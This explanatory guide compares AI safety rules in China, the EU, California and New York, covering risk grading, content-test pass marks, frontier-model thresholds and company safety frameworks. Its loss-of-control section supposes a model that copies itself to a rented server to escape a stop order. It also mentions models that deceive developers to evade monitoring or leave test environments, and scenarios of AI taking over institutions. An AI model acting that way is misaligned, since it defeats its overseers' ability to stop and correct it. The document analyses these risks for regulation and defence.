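Version 2.0 introduced risk grading. SESEC lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. TC260 bases the grade on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Version 3.0 keeps these three factors, and its Chinese wording allows for others. Developers should check the five levels against Appendix 1 of version 3.0 before using them in a record.

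Suppose the pharmacy chain uses its chatbot in China, and a national health app later adopts the same product. At the error rates assumed earlier, 10,000 drug questions a year lead to one serious injury every two years.

| | One pharmacy chain | National health app |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Drug advice to the public | Drug advice to the public |
| Level of intelligence | Answers questions, takes no action | Answers questions, takes no action |
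| Scale | 10,000 drug questions a year | 10 million drug questions a year |
| Expected serious injuries a year | 0.5 | 500 |
| Plausible grade | Moderate | Major |

These grades are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably grade the pharmacy's chatbot "considerable" because bad drug advice can kill. Sheehan and Singer call the grading system relatively high-level, and TC260 expects regulators in each sector to adapt it. A health regulator might decide how many users a service needs to count as large.

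The most important difference from European practice is how the Chinese framework treats scale. The chatbot's class under the AI Act depends mainly on its intended purpose, so the move to a national app would not change it. Under the Chinese factors, the chatbot can move up a level because more people use it, even if its code and purpose stay the same. Each customer faces the same danger, but an error now affects a thousand times as many people, and the grade should reflect that.

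The level of intelligence also affects the grade. If the chatbot became an agent that ordered medicines for customers, a mistake could send someone the wrong medicine before any pharmacist saw it. The pharmacy should then reassess the grade, even if the number of questions stayed the same.

None of the three factors measures how often the chatbot is wrong. If an update cut dangerous answers from 1% to 0.2%, the app's expected injuries would fall from 500 to 100 a year, but its scenario, intelligence and scale would stay the same. The grade is therefore best used to decide how much testing and oversight a system needs, and should not replace an estimate of residual risk.

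CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that version 3.0 puts more weight on matching safety measures to a system's grade. A detailed grading method is still missing. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading AI applications. Companies that grade their own systems in the meantime should record their reasons, because a later standard may define the grades differently.

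### What developers, providers and users should do

In its principles, TC260 assigns safety responsibilities to model developers, service providers and users. Version 1.0 had separate guidelines for each role, but the guidelines in version 3.0 follow four stages. The table pairs those stages with measures from versions 1.0 and 2.0, many of which appear in Geopolitechs' summary of version 2.0.

| Stage in version 3.0 | Mainly concerns | Measures from earlier versions |
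|---|---|---|
| Developing models and algorithms | Model developers | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training (1.0 and 2.0). Be able to return to an earlier version of the model (2.0) |
| Building and deploying applications | Service providers | Remove features that people might abuse (1.0). Check outside tools for vulnerabilities (2.0) |
| Operating applications | Service providers | Keep logs and watermark output (2.0) |
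| Using applications | Users | Avoid entering sensitive data and relying on AI too much (2.0) |

Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in the guidelines of version 2.0. Elsewhere, version 2.0 includes stronger controls for extreme situations. TC260 proposed "circuit breakers" and one-click controls, and wanted humans to keep the final say at critical stages. For the pharmacy, a modest version of these controls would be a switch that immediately sends every drug question to a pharmacist.

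SESEC expects the life-cycle approach to leave fewer gaps, and it probably will, because developers can overlook a problem that arises between two roles. However, assigning a duty to a stage doesn't settle who must carry it out. If a software company deploys the chatbot and the pharmacy runs it, each may assume that the other keeps the logs. The contract should say who does, and both companies' records should name the same person.

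According to CCTV News, companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal, while the government improves rules, standards and monitoring. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that drafted version 3.0, described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the broadcaster that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. All three fall under the inherent class, so a developer may find that a risk listed there has no established test. The developer should then devise its own test and record the method.

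Users of open models should read version 3.0 with particular care. In a longer version of the interview with Wen, reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter said that version 3.0 names prohibited conduct in downloading and using such models. The framework is voluntary, so its prohibitions carry no penalties of their own, but companies can use them to see which conduct regulators are likely to object to.

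### How much weight the framework carries

The framework is not legally binding, but other rules prohibit some of the conduct it covers, such as unlawfully collecting personal data.

Wen still considers the framework important. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to assess companies, and adds that companies that follow it may win more trust from users. Wen is a scholar and cannot commit any regulator to using it this way. But the CAC guided the drafting and also supervises AI services, so its staff almost certainly know of the document when they examine a company. A provider that departs from a recommendation would be wise to record why.

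Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 of the framework was meant primarily for a domestic audience, although the framework's official English translation and calls for international cooperation suggest a diplomatic purpose. TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event a week before the United Nations General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. Within four months of version 1.0's release, TC260 had also drafted a plan of the domestic technical standards needed to put it into practice.

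That record is the best reason for a developer to take the framework seriously. Some of the planned standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were already in effect when Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and other regulatory tools much faster than the United States does with NIST's framework.

Geopolitechs adds that the CAC might prefer this route because the annual updates let it keep its influence without new binding laws, which it has not rushed to issue since its rules on generative AI. If so, developers who wait for a new AI statute could miss most of the changes that affect them, because those changes will arrive as standards.

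The framework is weaker evidence of which risks matter most to the government. Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 risks in version 2.0 and leave open how the government prioritizes them. So far, China has written its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and secondarily to address privacy, discrimination and jobs. Sheehan and Singer do not expect this to change, but they see the new attention to open models, weapons and loss of control as a real attempt to prepare for large-scale risks.

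Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, goes further in an official explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote, writing that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Version 3.0 partly supports this, since TC260 now wants to study common principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. But the same paragraph names innovation and development as the top priority, and Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives development more weight than risk in practice as well.

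Enforceable standards are a better guide to China's priorities than the amount of space the framework gives each entry. Labelling of AI-generated content was among the first entries to become a standard, which fits the government's long-standing concern with content. A standard that set a pass mark for shutdown tests would be much stronger evidence that loss of control has become a priority than another paragraph about it in a later version of the framework.

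## Meeting China's detailed standards for AI services and systems

Unlike TC260's framework, China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 contains pass marks. It sets basic safety requirements for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, whether through a chat window or a programming interface. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 released in February 2024.

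The English translation, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It is best read alongside the Chinese original, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), because it contains at least one potentially serious error. In the translation, a provider that trains on personal information must obtain people's consent "and" meet other legal conditions, but the Chinese text has "or", so another legal ground can replace consent.

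### The 31 content risks

Appendix A of the standard lists 31 risks in five classes:

| Class | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography |
| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
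| A.4 Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, damaging a reputation, invading privacy |
| A.5 Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, content that is no help to the user |

The last class concerns services with higher safety needs, such as medical information, counselling and finance. The pharmacy chatbot's answer about warfarin belongs in this class because it is grossly inaccurate, and also under A.4 because it endangers a customer's health. This list covers only content, while the three classes of TC260's framework also cover robots, agents and loss of control.

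### The thresholds

Some of the numbers are in the standard's main text, and others are in Appendix B, which describes assessment methods "for reference".

| What the provider checks | Threshold | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Exclude it if more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy | Main text |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, 96% clean | Appendix B |
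| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of each type, 98% clean | Appendix B |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly | Appendix B |
| Questions for testing output | At least 2,000, updated monthly | Appendix B |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, updated monthly | Appendix B |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, updated monthly | Appendix B |
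| Output free of all 31 risks | At least 90% | Main text |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 95% | Appendix B |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 5% | Appendix B |

"Type" here means text, images, audio or video. "Illegal and unhealthy" mainly means content with any of the 29 risks in the first four classes. Even if a source stays below the 5% limit, the provider must filter all the data before training. In a manual check of 4,000 texts after filtering, at most 160 may fail.

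The standard's main text requires the 90% pass rate, while the appendix gives sample sizes and refusal rates as one way of assessing it. This distinction matters if a provider wants to use another method. TC260's older *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) made the samples and refusal rates mandatory but only recommended the sizes of the question banks and keyword library.

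### One assessment, worked through

Suppose a company wants to release a general chatbot that writes only Chinese text. It draws the smallest samples that Appendix B allows and gets these invented results:

| Test | Questions | Failures allowed | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content, judged by people | 1,000 | 100 | 84 |
| Unsafe content, judged by software | 1,000 | 100 | 61 |
| Should refuse, but answers | 300 | 15 | 9 |
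| Should answer, but refuses | 300 | 15 | 19 |

The company asks 2,600 questions, though some may repeat because the first two samples come from the same bank. Up to 230 answers may fail in total, and the chatbot has only 173 failures. It still fails the assessment because it refused four more questions than the last test allows. Missing any of the expected results makes the model's output non-compliant, however good its other results are.

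The last test checks whether a chatbot refuses too many questions, because one that refused every question would pass the other three tests perfectly. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A general chatbot therefore cannot avoid Chinese politics altogether. A specialised one can avoid more topics. The pharmacy, for example, could leave history out of this question bank if it added history to the questions its chatbot should refuse.

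TC260-003 itself sets no penalty for failing an item. The provider marks the item "does not conform" and explains why. It can show that a different measure achieves the same effect, or describe what it has done so far and how it will meet the requirement later. One failed mandatory item changes the overall conclusion from "fully met" to "partially met". If the provider does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part must sign the report. Few managers will want to sign a report with a failed item, so the provider would probably make the chatbot less cautious and test it again before filing.

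### Why providers follow a recommended standard

GB/T 45654 is formally a recommendation, but the binding Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services give it practical force. The CAC and six other state bodies issued the measures on 10 July 2023. The measures require providers of public services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to assess the services' safety and file with the authorities.

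TC260-003 links the measures to the tests by directing providers that file to carry out the assessment it describes and submit the report. The introduction to GB/T 45654 also lists filing, testing and evaluation as the standard's purposes, and the standard serves as a reference for regulators and outside assessors. A provider could use its own method, but it would then have to justify that method to reviewers who work from the standard, and most companies would find it easier to ask 2,600 questions.

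A general chatbot clearly requires filing. It is less clear whether the pharmacy's chatbot does, so the company should ask the regulator before launch.

The two documents share the list of 31 risks and most of the numbers, but they differ in ways that affect a provider's records:

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's base model | Only if that company has filed it | No rule |
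| Users who repeatedly enter illegal content | Suspend after three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and publishes the limit |
| Chips and software | Assess the security of supply | No such assessment |
| Models that run on a user's device | No specific rules | Security module, logs and updates |
| Hidden backdoors in the model | No specific check | Regular checks |
| Deception, self-replication, malware and weapons | Pay attention to these long-term risks | Not mentioned |

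The absence of the rule on base models does not necessarily permit a company to build on a foreign model. The rule concerned which models the authorities had on file, and they can still ask about that when they review the service.

CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the new standard, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release models. This doubt seems better founded for updates than for launches, because the filing at launch gives the regulator a chance to object. After launch, the provider must organise its own reassessment following "important" updates, but the standard doesn't define that term.

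### What a 90% pass rate measures

Users should see unsafe answers far less often than the 10% limit allows, because the test uses questions designed around the 31 risks and covers what the model produces before any filter. Most people ask a chatbot about things like recipes and homework, and the provider must also screen what users enter. The pass rate therefore describes the model's behaviour on difficult questions, and a provider that wants to know how often its finished service harms people has to measure that separately.

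The result also depends on which questions happen to be sampled. If a model gives unsafe answers to 11% of a large question bank, it has about a one in six chance of passing a test of 1,000 questions drawn from that bank. Neither document limits the number of attempts. Over six attempts, each with a new sample, the chance of passing at least once is about two in three. Anyone checking a provider's file should therefore ask for the results of every attempt.

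The provider also writes the test questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, but doesn't require different questions for the final assessment. A model trained on the test questions will do well on them but may not do well on others. The monthly updates help if the new questions differ substantially from the old ones, so the provider should keep a set that its training team never sees.

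The most serious weakness is that every failure counts equally, whatever the harm. Suppose the pharmacy tests its chatbot with a bank of 2,000 questions, including 20 on danger to health and 20 on gross inaccuracy, the minimum for each risk. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of those 40 questions. If the chatbot got all 20 wrong and everything else right, it would pass with 98%.

The standard also requires medical information services to have protective measures suited to their level of risk, so an assessor could still object to such a chatbot. But it sets no maximum rate of dangerous medical answers. The pharmacy therefore still needs its own 0.2% limit and its 1,500 test questions.

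An overall pass rate can also hide failure in one language. The question bank must cover every language the service supports, but there is no minimum number of questions for each. If 8% of the questions were in English and the model failed all of them, it could still pass with 92%. The provider should report results by risk and by language. This takes little extra work because Appendix B already calls for rules to identify each of the 31 risks.

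### Political content in the same score

An answer that harms China's national image lowers the score by one point in a thousand, the same as one that endangers somebody's health. But the standard requires more questions about the first risk. Each risk in A.1 and A.2 needs at least 50 questions, while each of the others needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 75% of them about A.1 and A.2. The provider can distribute the remaining 870 of the 2,000 required questions as it likes.

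CSET's broader objection to the State Administration for Market Regulation's May 2024 draft, *Cybersecurity Technology*, was that it mainly aimed to stop AI from generating content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET has a similar objection to a draft standard on training data. It points out in the introduction to its *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm.

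The objection is valid for political censorship but not for the whole list. CSET's own examples of objectionable content include hate speech, defamation and copyright infringement, which many democracies also restrict. Only three of the 31 entries directly protect the state and its unity, though others, especially "false and harmful information", are broad enough to also cover political speech.

Chinese officials see these subjects as parts of one task. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". According to *《医学人工智能治理综合评价指标体系》解读*, an explainer on the Shenzhen health authority's website, the generative AI measures are meant to promote healthy development and to protect national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights. 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that at a press conference in September 2026, CAC official Wang Lihong listed five current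 AI risks, including unreliable technology, extreme loss of control, and misuse that damages social order and ethical boundaries.

One regulator checks both political content and health risks because it has to enforce Chinese law on both, but that doesn't explain why a single percentage should combine them. Separate pass marks for each class would serve the same aims and stop good political answers from hiding bad medical ones. Until such marks exist, a buyer outside China can learn little about a chatbot's safety from its overall score.

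### Managing risks under YD/T 7173-2026

A second standard, YD/T 7173-2026, covers how organisations manage the risks of AI systems, including systems that don't generate content. It applies to organisations that develop or use AI and, like GB/T 45654, is a recommended standard. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, wrote it with 22 universities, research institutes and companies. The ministry approved it in July, and it took effect on 1 November 2026.

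The standard provides a table of assessment methods, a checklist for finding risks, and two reports, one on the assessment and one on the response. According to the journalist 宋 (2026) in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, each category in the checklist contains several sources of risk and the capabilities needed to control them. For example, the category for application services includes failing to explain a model's limits, letting unlabelled false content spread widely, and processing personal information without consent.

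The organisation then grades each risk it has found as low, medium, high or severe. 宋 gives examples for the two ends of the scale:

| Grade | The standard's example | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Small financial loss or damage to an organisation's reputation | The chatbot quotes a wrong price and the chain refunds a few customers |
| Severe | Key operations stop, critical data leak, or an organisation suffers severe financial loss or a complete loss of reputation | The chatbot reveals the medication records of all customers |

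The standard's examples include damage to other organisations, so a supplier cannot grade a failure as low just because the loss falls on its customer. The examples are less useful for the warfarin patient, whose injury might cost the pharmacy very little. The company should grade injuries by the harm to the patient, as it would under the European draft.

The standard calls risks that the organisation cannot accept "hidden dangers" (隐患), a term also used in Chinese workplace safety rules, and classes them as major, moderate or general. A record therefore needs one column for the risk's grade and another that either marks the risk as acceptable or gives its hidden danger level. With only one column, a reader could mistake a "moderate" hidden danger for a medium risk that nobody has to treat.

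To control risks, a system needs eight capabilities. The right-hand column suggests evidence that the pharmacy could keep for each:

| Capability | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Monthly checks of a random sample of answers |
| Controllability | A tested switch that sends all drug questions to a pharmacist |
| Security | Tests with hidden instructions on web pages |
| Fairness | Error rates for each language |
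| Transparency | A notice that customers are talking to AI |
| Explainability | The passage in the drug leaflet behind each answer |
| Privacy protection | A date for deleting each conversation |
| Accountability | Logs that an outside auditor can examine |

宋 describes more specific requirements for three of these. Reliability requires "value alignment", meaning measures that keep output in line with its intended goals and ethical norms. Transparency requires visible and hidden labels or watermarks on generated content. Accountability requires audits that independently verify how the system runs and what it produces, with a channel for outside supervision.

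An organisation can use this standard to manage problems that the content test misses. At a forum in October 2026, CAICT's vice-president, Ao Li, said that AI risks were moving from "saying the wrong thing" to "doing the wrong thing" and had begun to cause real financial losses. He added that models change so quickly between versions that one assessment cannot establish their long-term safety (凤凰网's *信通院副院长敖立：AI风险正从“说错话”向“做错事”转变，已造成实质经济损失* (2026)). The argument is sound, although CAICT assesses AI risks for insurers and so stands to gain from frequent assessments. A chatbot that passed all four content tests in March may behave differently after an update in April, and none of those tests would show whether it can safely order medicines.

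Insurance may also give YD/T 7173 more force than its status as a recommended industry standard suggests. CAICT works with the insurer PICC and the reinsurer China Re, and defines each risk by its trigger, frequency and severity. In September it began taking a company's AI agent through the risk assessment for a liability policy. The next step for YD/T 7173 is trials in fields such as finance and healthcare. If insurers start asking for the standard's reports before they offer cover, companies that want a policy will have to produce them, even if regulators never require them.

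## Classifying the severe risks of frontier models

The laws on frontier models deal with events that could kill dozens of people or cause a billion dollars of damage. A dangerous answer about warfarin, which counts as one failure in a thousand in China's content test, falls outside these laws. They place duties on the company that trains the model, but none on the pharmacy that builds a chatbot on it.

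### Which models and developers count

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. These are hard to measure before training ends, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

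The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Under Annex XIII, it must consider the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

The threshold is ten times higher in California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and in New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both laws impose their most extensive duties only on companies with large revenues.

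| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10^25 (presumption) | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million in the previous year | Over $500 million in the previous year |
| Power to designate a smaller model | Yes | No | No |
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

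Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU presumes that this model poses systemic risk, but neither state's law classes it as a frontier model. If the developer then spends another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total passes 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model in both states, because their laws also count later training. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model normally isn't covered, since a "frontier developer" must have used that much computing power itself.

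A threshold set at a fixed number of operations will become outdated, so SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. The legislators also conceded that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks.

Guides to the RAISE Act written before the spring of 2026 are out of date. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The amendment, signed on 27 March 2026 according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, removed that ban and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

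### Which risks count

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess.

| Risk in the Code | What it covers | Counterpart in both state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making such attacks much easier or more damaging | Expert-level help in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
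| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on power grids | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | None |

The state laws also cover acts by a model without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. Any of these kinds of conduct counts as a catastrophic risk only if it is foreseeable that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The laws don't count a fall in a company's share price as damage, and they exclude harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

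The Code sets no such figures. Its signatories must also look for risks other than the four it names that could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and must decide for themselves what counts as large-scale.

Numerical thresholds make a law easier to apply, but they leave gaps. If a model ran a scam that took $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the losses would total $2 billion, yet a lawyer could argue that these were 200,000 separate incidents. The clause on cyberattacks excludes attacks carried out under human oversight, so it doesn't cover a model's attack on a power grid if a criminal gang directs every step, however many people are harmed. The Code treats such an attack as a central case of cyber offence. A developer that has tested only for autonomous attacks, as the state laws seem to encourage, still has to do much of the work required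 in Europe.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers California and EU law in one document and uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. Anyone checking such a document should ask which law each risk falls under, because the shared term also covers manipulation, which California's definition does not include.

### The Code's procedure

Signatories describe their method in a Safety and Security Framework and then apply it to each model. In this invented example, a developer assesses the risk of cyber offence.

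| Step | What the Code requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | List possible systemic risks, always including the four named ones | Cyber offence |
| Model scenarios | Describe how the risk could lead to harm | A gang with modest skills uses the model to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom |
| Set risk tiers | Define measurable levels, including at least one that the model has not reached | The top tier starts when the model, unaided, can take over 25% of simulated company networks |
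| Evaluate | Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is | The model takes over 3 of 20 networks |
| Accept or not | Compare the results with the tiers, with a safety margin | 15% is below 25%, but the test was small |
| Mitigate | Add safeguards and assess again, or hold the model back | Only vetted security firms get the cyber features |
| Report | Send a model report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time of release | The report gives the results and the reasons for the decision |

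With only 20 networks tested, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, so the developer cannot rule out that the model has already reached the top tier. If the model took control of 15 of 100 networks, the range would narrow to between 9% and 24%, with the upper end just below the top tier's threshold. The safety margin is meant to cover this kind of uncertainty, but the Code lets the developer decide how wide to make it.

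The Code also leaves the 25% to the developer, much as the European draft on risk management lets each provider set its own limit. But the Code normally requires independent outside evaluators, except when a model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Outsiders can tell the AI Office that a tier looks too lenient, and the AI Office can object.

Someone inside the company must also be responsible for managing these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which divides this responsibility into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a board committee might oversee cyber risk, the head of product own it, a chief risk officer monitor it, and internal auditors check the work of all three. They all need enough staff, money,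 information and computing power.

### EU duties and enforcement

The Act itself contains the binding duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open models. For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

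- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its hardware against attacks

A provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets these duties. But the Code gives no presumption of conformity, so the Commission can still find that a signatory's measures fall short. A provider that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies. Signing can still help a provider that faces a fine, because the Commission considers commitments under the Code when it sets the fine.

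Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. For these evaluations, it can require access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. If it finds a problem, it can order the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

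### Duties in California and New York

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish and follow one that describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Publish and follow one that describes "in detail" how it "handles" them |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers. Large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The same |
| Risks from internal use (large developers) | Summary every three months to the Office of Emergency Services, or on a schedule the company sets | Summary every three months to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule |
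| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | The same |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | The same |
| Registration (large developers) | None | File a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs |
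| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage these risks, and an anonymous channel at large developers | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The ten topics include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. Internal use matters because a developer may run its most capable model for months before anyone outside the company sees it.

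Both penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a report on it and disclose incidents, but neither clause sets a fine if it doesn't. These fines are also small for the largest companies. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $1 million (0.005% of turnover) for one violation in California, compared with up to $600 million (3%) in the EU.

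SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. If someone steals the weights of a frontier model, the developer has to report the theft as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death or bodily injury, which may be a year later. Under the Code, developers report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a broader definition, under which property damage is enough. Using that definition for incident reports too would be a simple improvement.

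New York is preparing to enforce its law. Registration has opened, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a developer that sells across the United States has at least three state laws to check.

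### What counts as loss of control

Suppose a company tells its model to stop a long calculation, but the model has copied itself to a rented server and continues the calculation there. Staff find and delete the copy after three days, at a cost of $40,000, and nobody is hurt. Whether this counts as a loss of control depends on how the term is defined.

| Definition | Test | The runaway calculation |
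|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Can people reliably direct, modify or shut down the model? | A clear warning sign, though too small to be systemic by itself |
| State laws, catastrophic risk | Could a model that evades control foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage? | Only if a much worse outcome was foreseeable |
| State laws, critical safety incident | Did loss of control cause death or bodily injury? | No |
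| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Is the system operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it? | No, because staff could find and delete the copy |

China's framework spreads the idea across all three of its risk classes, so there the same event could produce several entries.

The company might still have to report the event in California on another ground. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, this is a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, provided that it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. The company would therefore have to establish whether the model hid its copy or made one that nobody noticed, which may be hard to tell from the logs.

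Because of this gap, SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The hack was one of several cases in which models left their test environments. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the narrower scope a mistake.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. It then compared them by severity, meaning how many people are harmed and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. The scenarios fell into three groups:

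- **Deviation**: some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
- **Bounded loss of control**: great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control**: permanent and of the greatest possible severity, ending in human extinction.

The runaway calculation counts as a deviation. If the copy had shut down hospitals across several states for a month, the event would count as bounded. With this scale, a company can record a small case instead of ignoring it or calling it a catastrophe. This is useful because small cases are the only ones a company can learn from safely. However, the scale has a gap between the second and third groups. If AI systems permanently took over a country's institutions and most people survived, the event would be too lasting for the second group and not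 deadly enough for the third.

Apollo doubts that tests of what a model can do, or tends to do, are mature enough to base rules on. It advises developers to start with what they can control now: where they deploy a model, which actions it can take and which permissions it has. In the example, the company could have denied the model any means of renting a server. These limits work whatever the model tends to do, but they get harder to maintain as customers pay for systems that can do more by themselves.

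### What company frameworks promise

California, New York and the EU Code all rely on documents that the developers write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI paper, examines how much those documents commit a company to. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

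Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the group's best practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

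The ceiling, which combines the best practices of all the companies, is more informative than the individual scores. A low individual score could mean that SaferAI's standard is too strict for a young industry, but the ceiling counts only promises that at least one company has already made. On governance, the typical company could more than triple its score by copying others. On analysis, even the combined best practices score only 39%, which suggests that some of the methods don't exist yet.

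Companies scored worst on the matters that the laws depend on most. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, which the Code's Commitment 8 now calls for in some form.

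Stelling and colleagues scored only companies' written frameworks, so a company with careful practices but a vague framework could score poorly. They acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement. SaferAI staff helped write the proposal behind the criteria, so the scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI's views. The scores date from 2025, before either state law applied.

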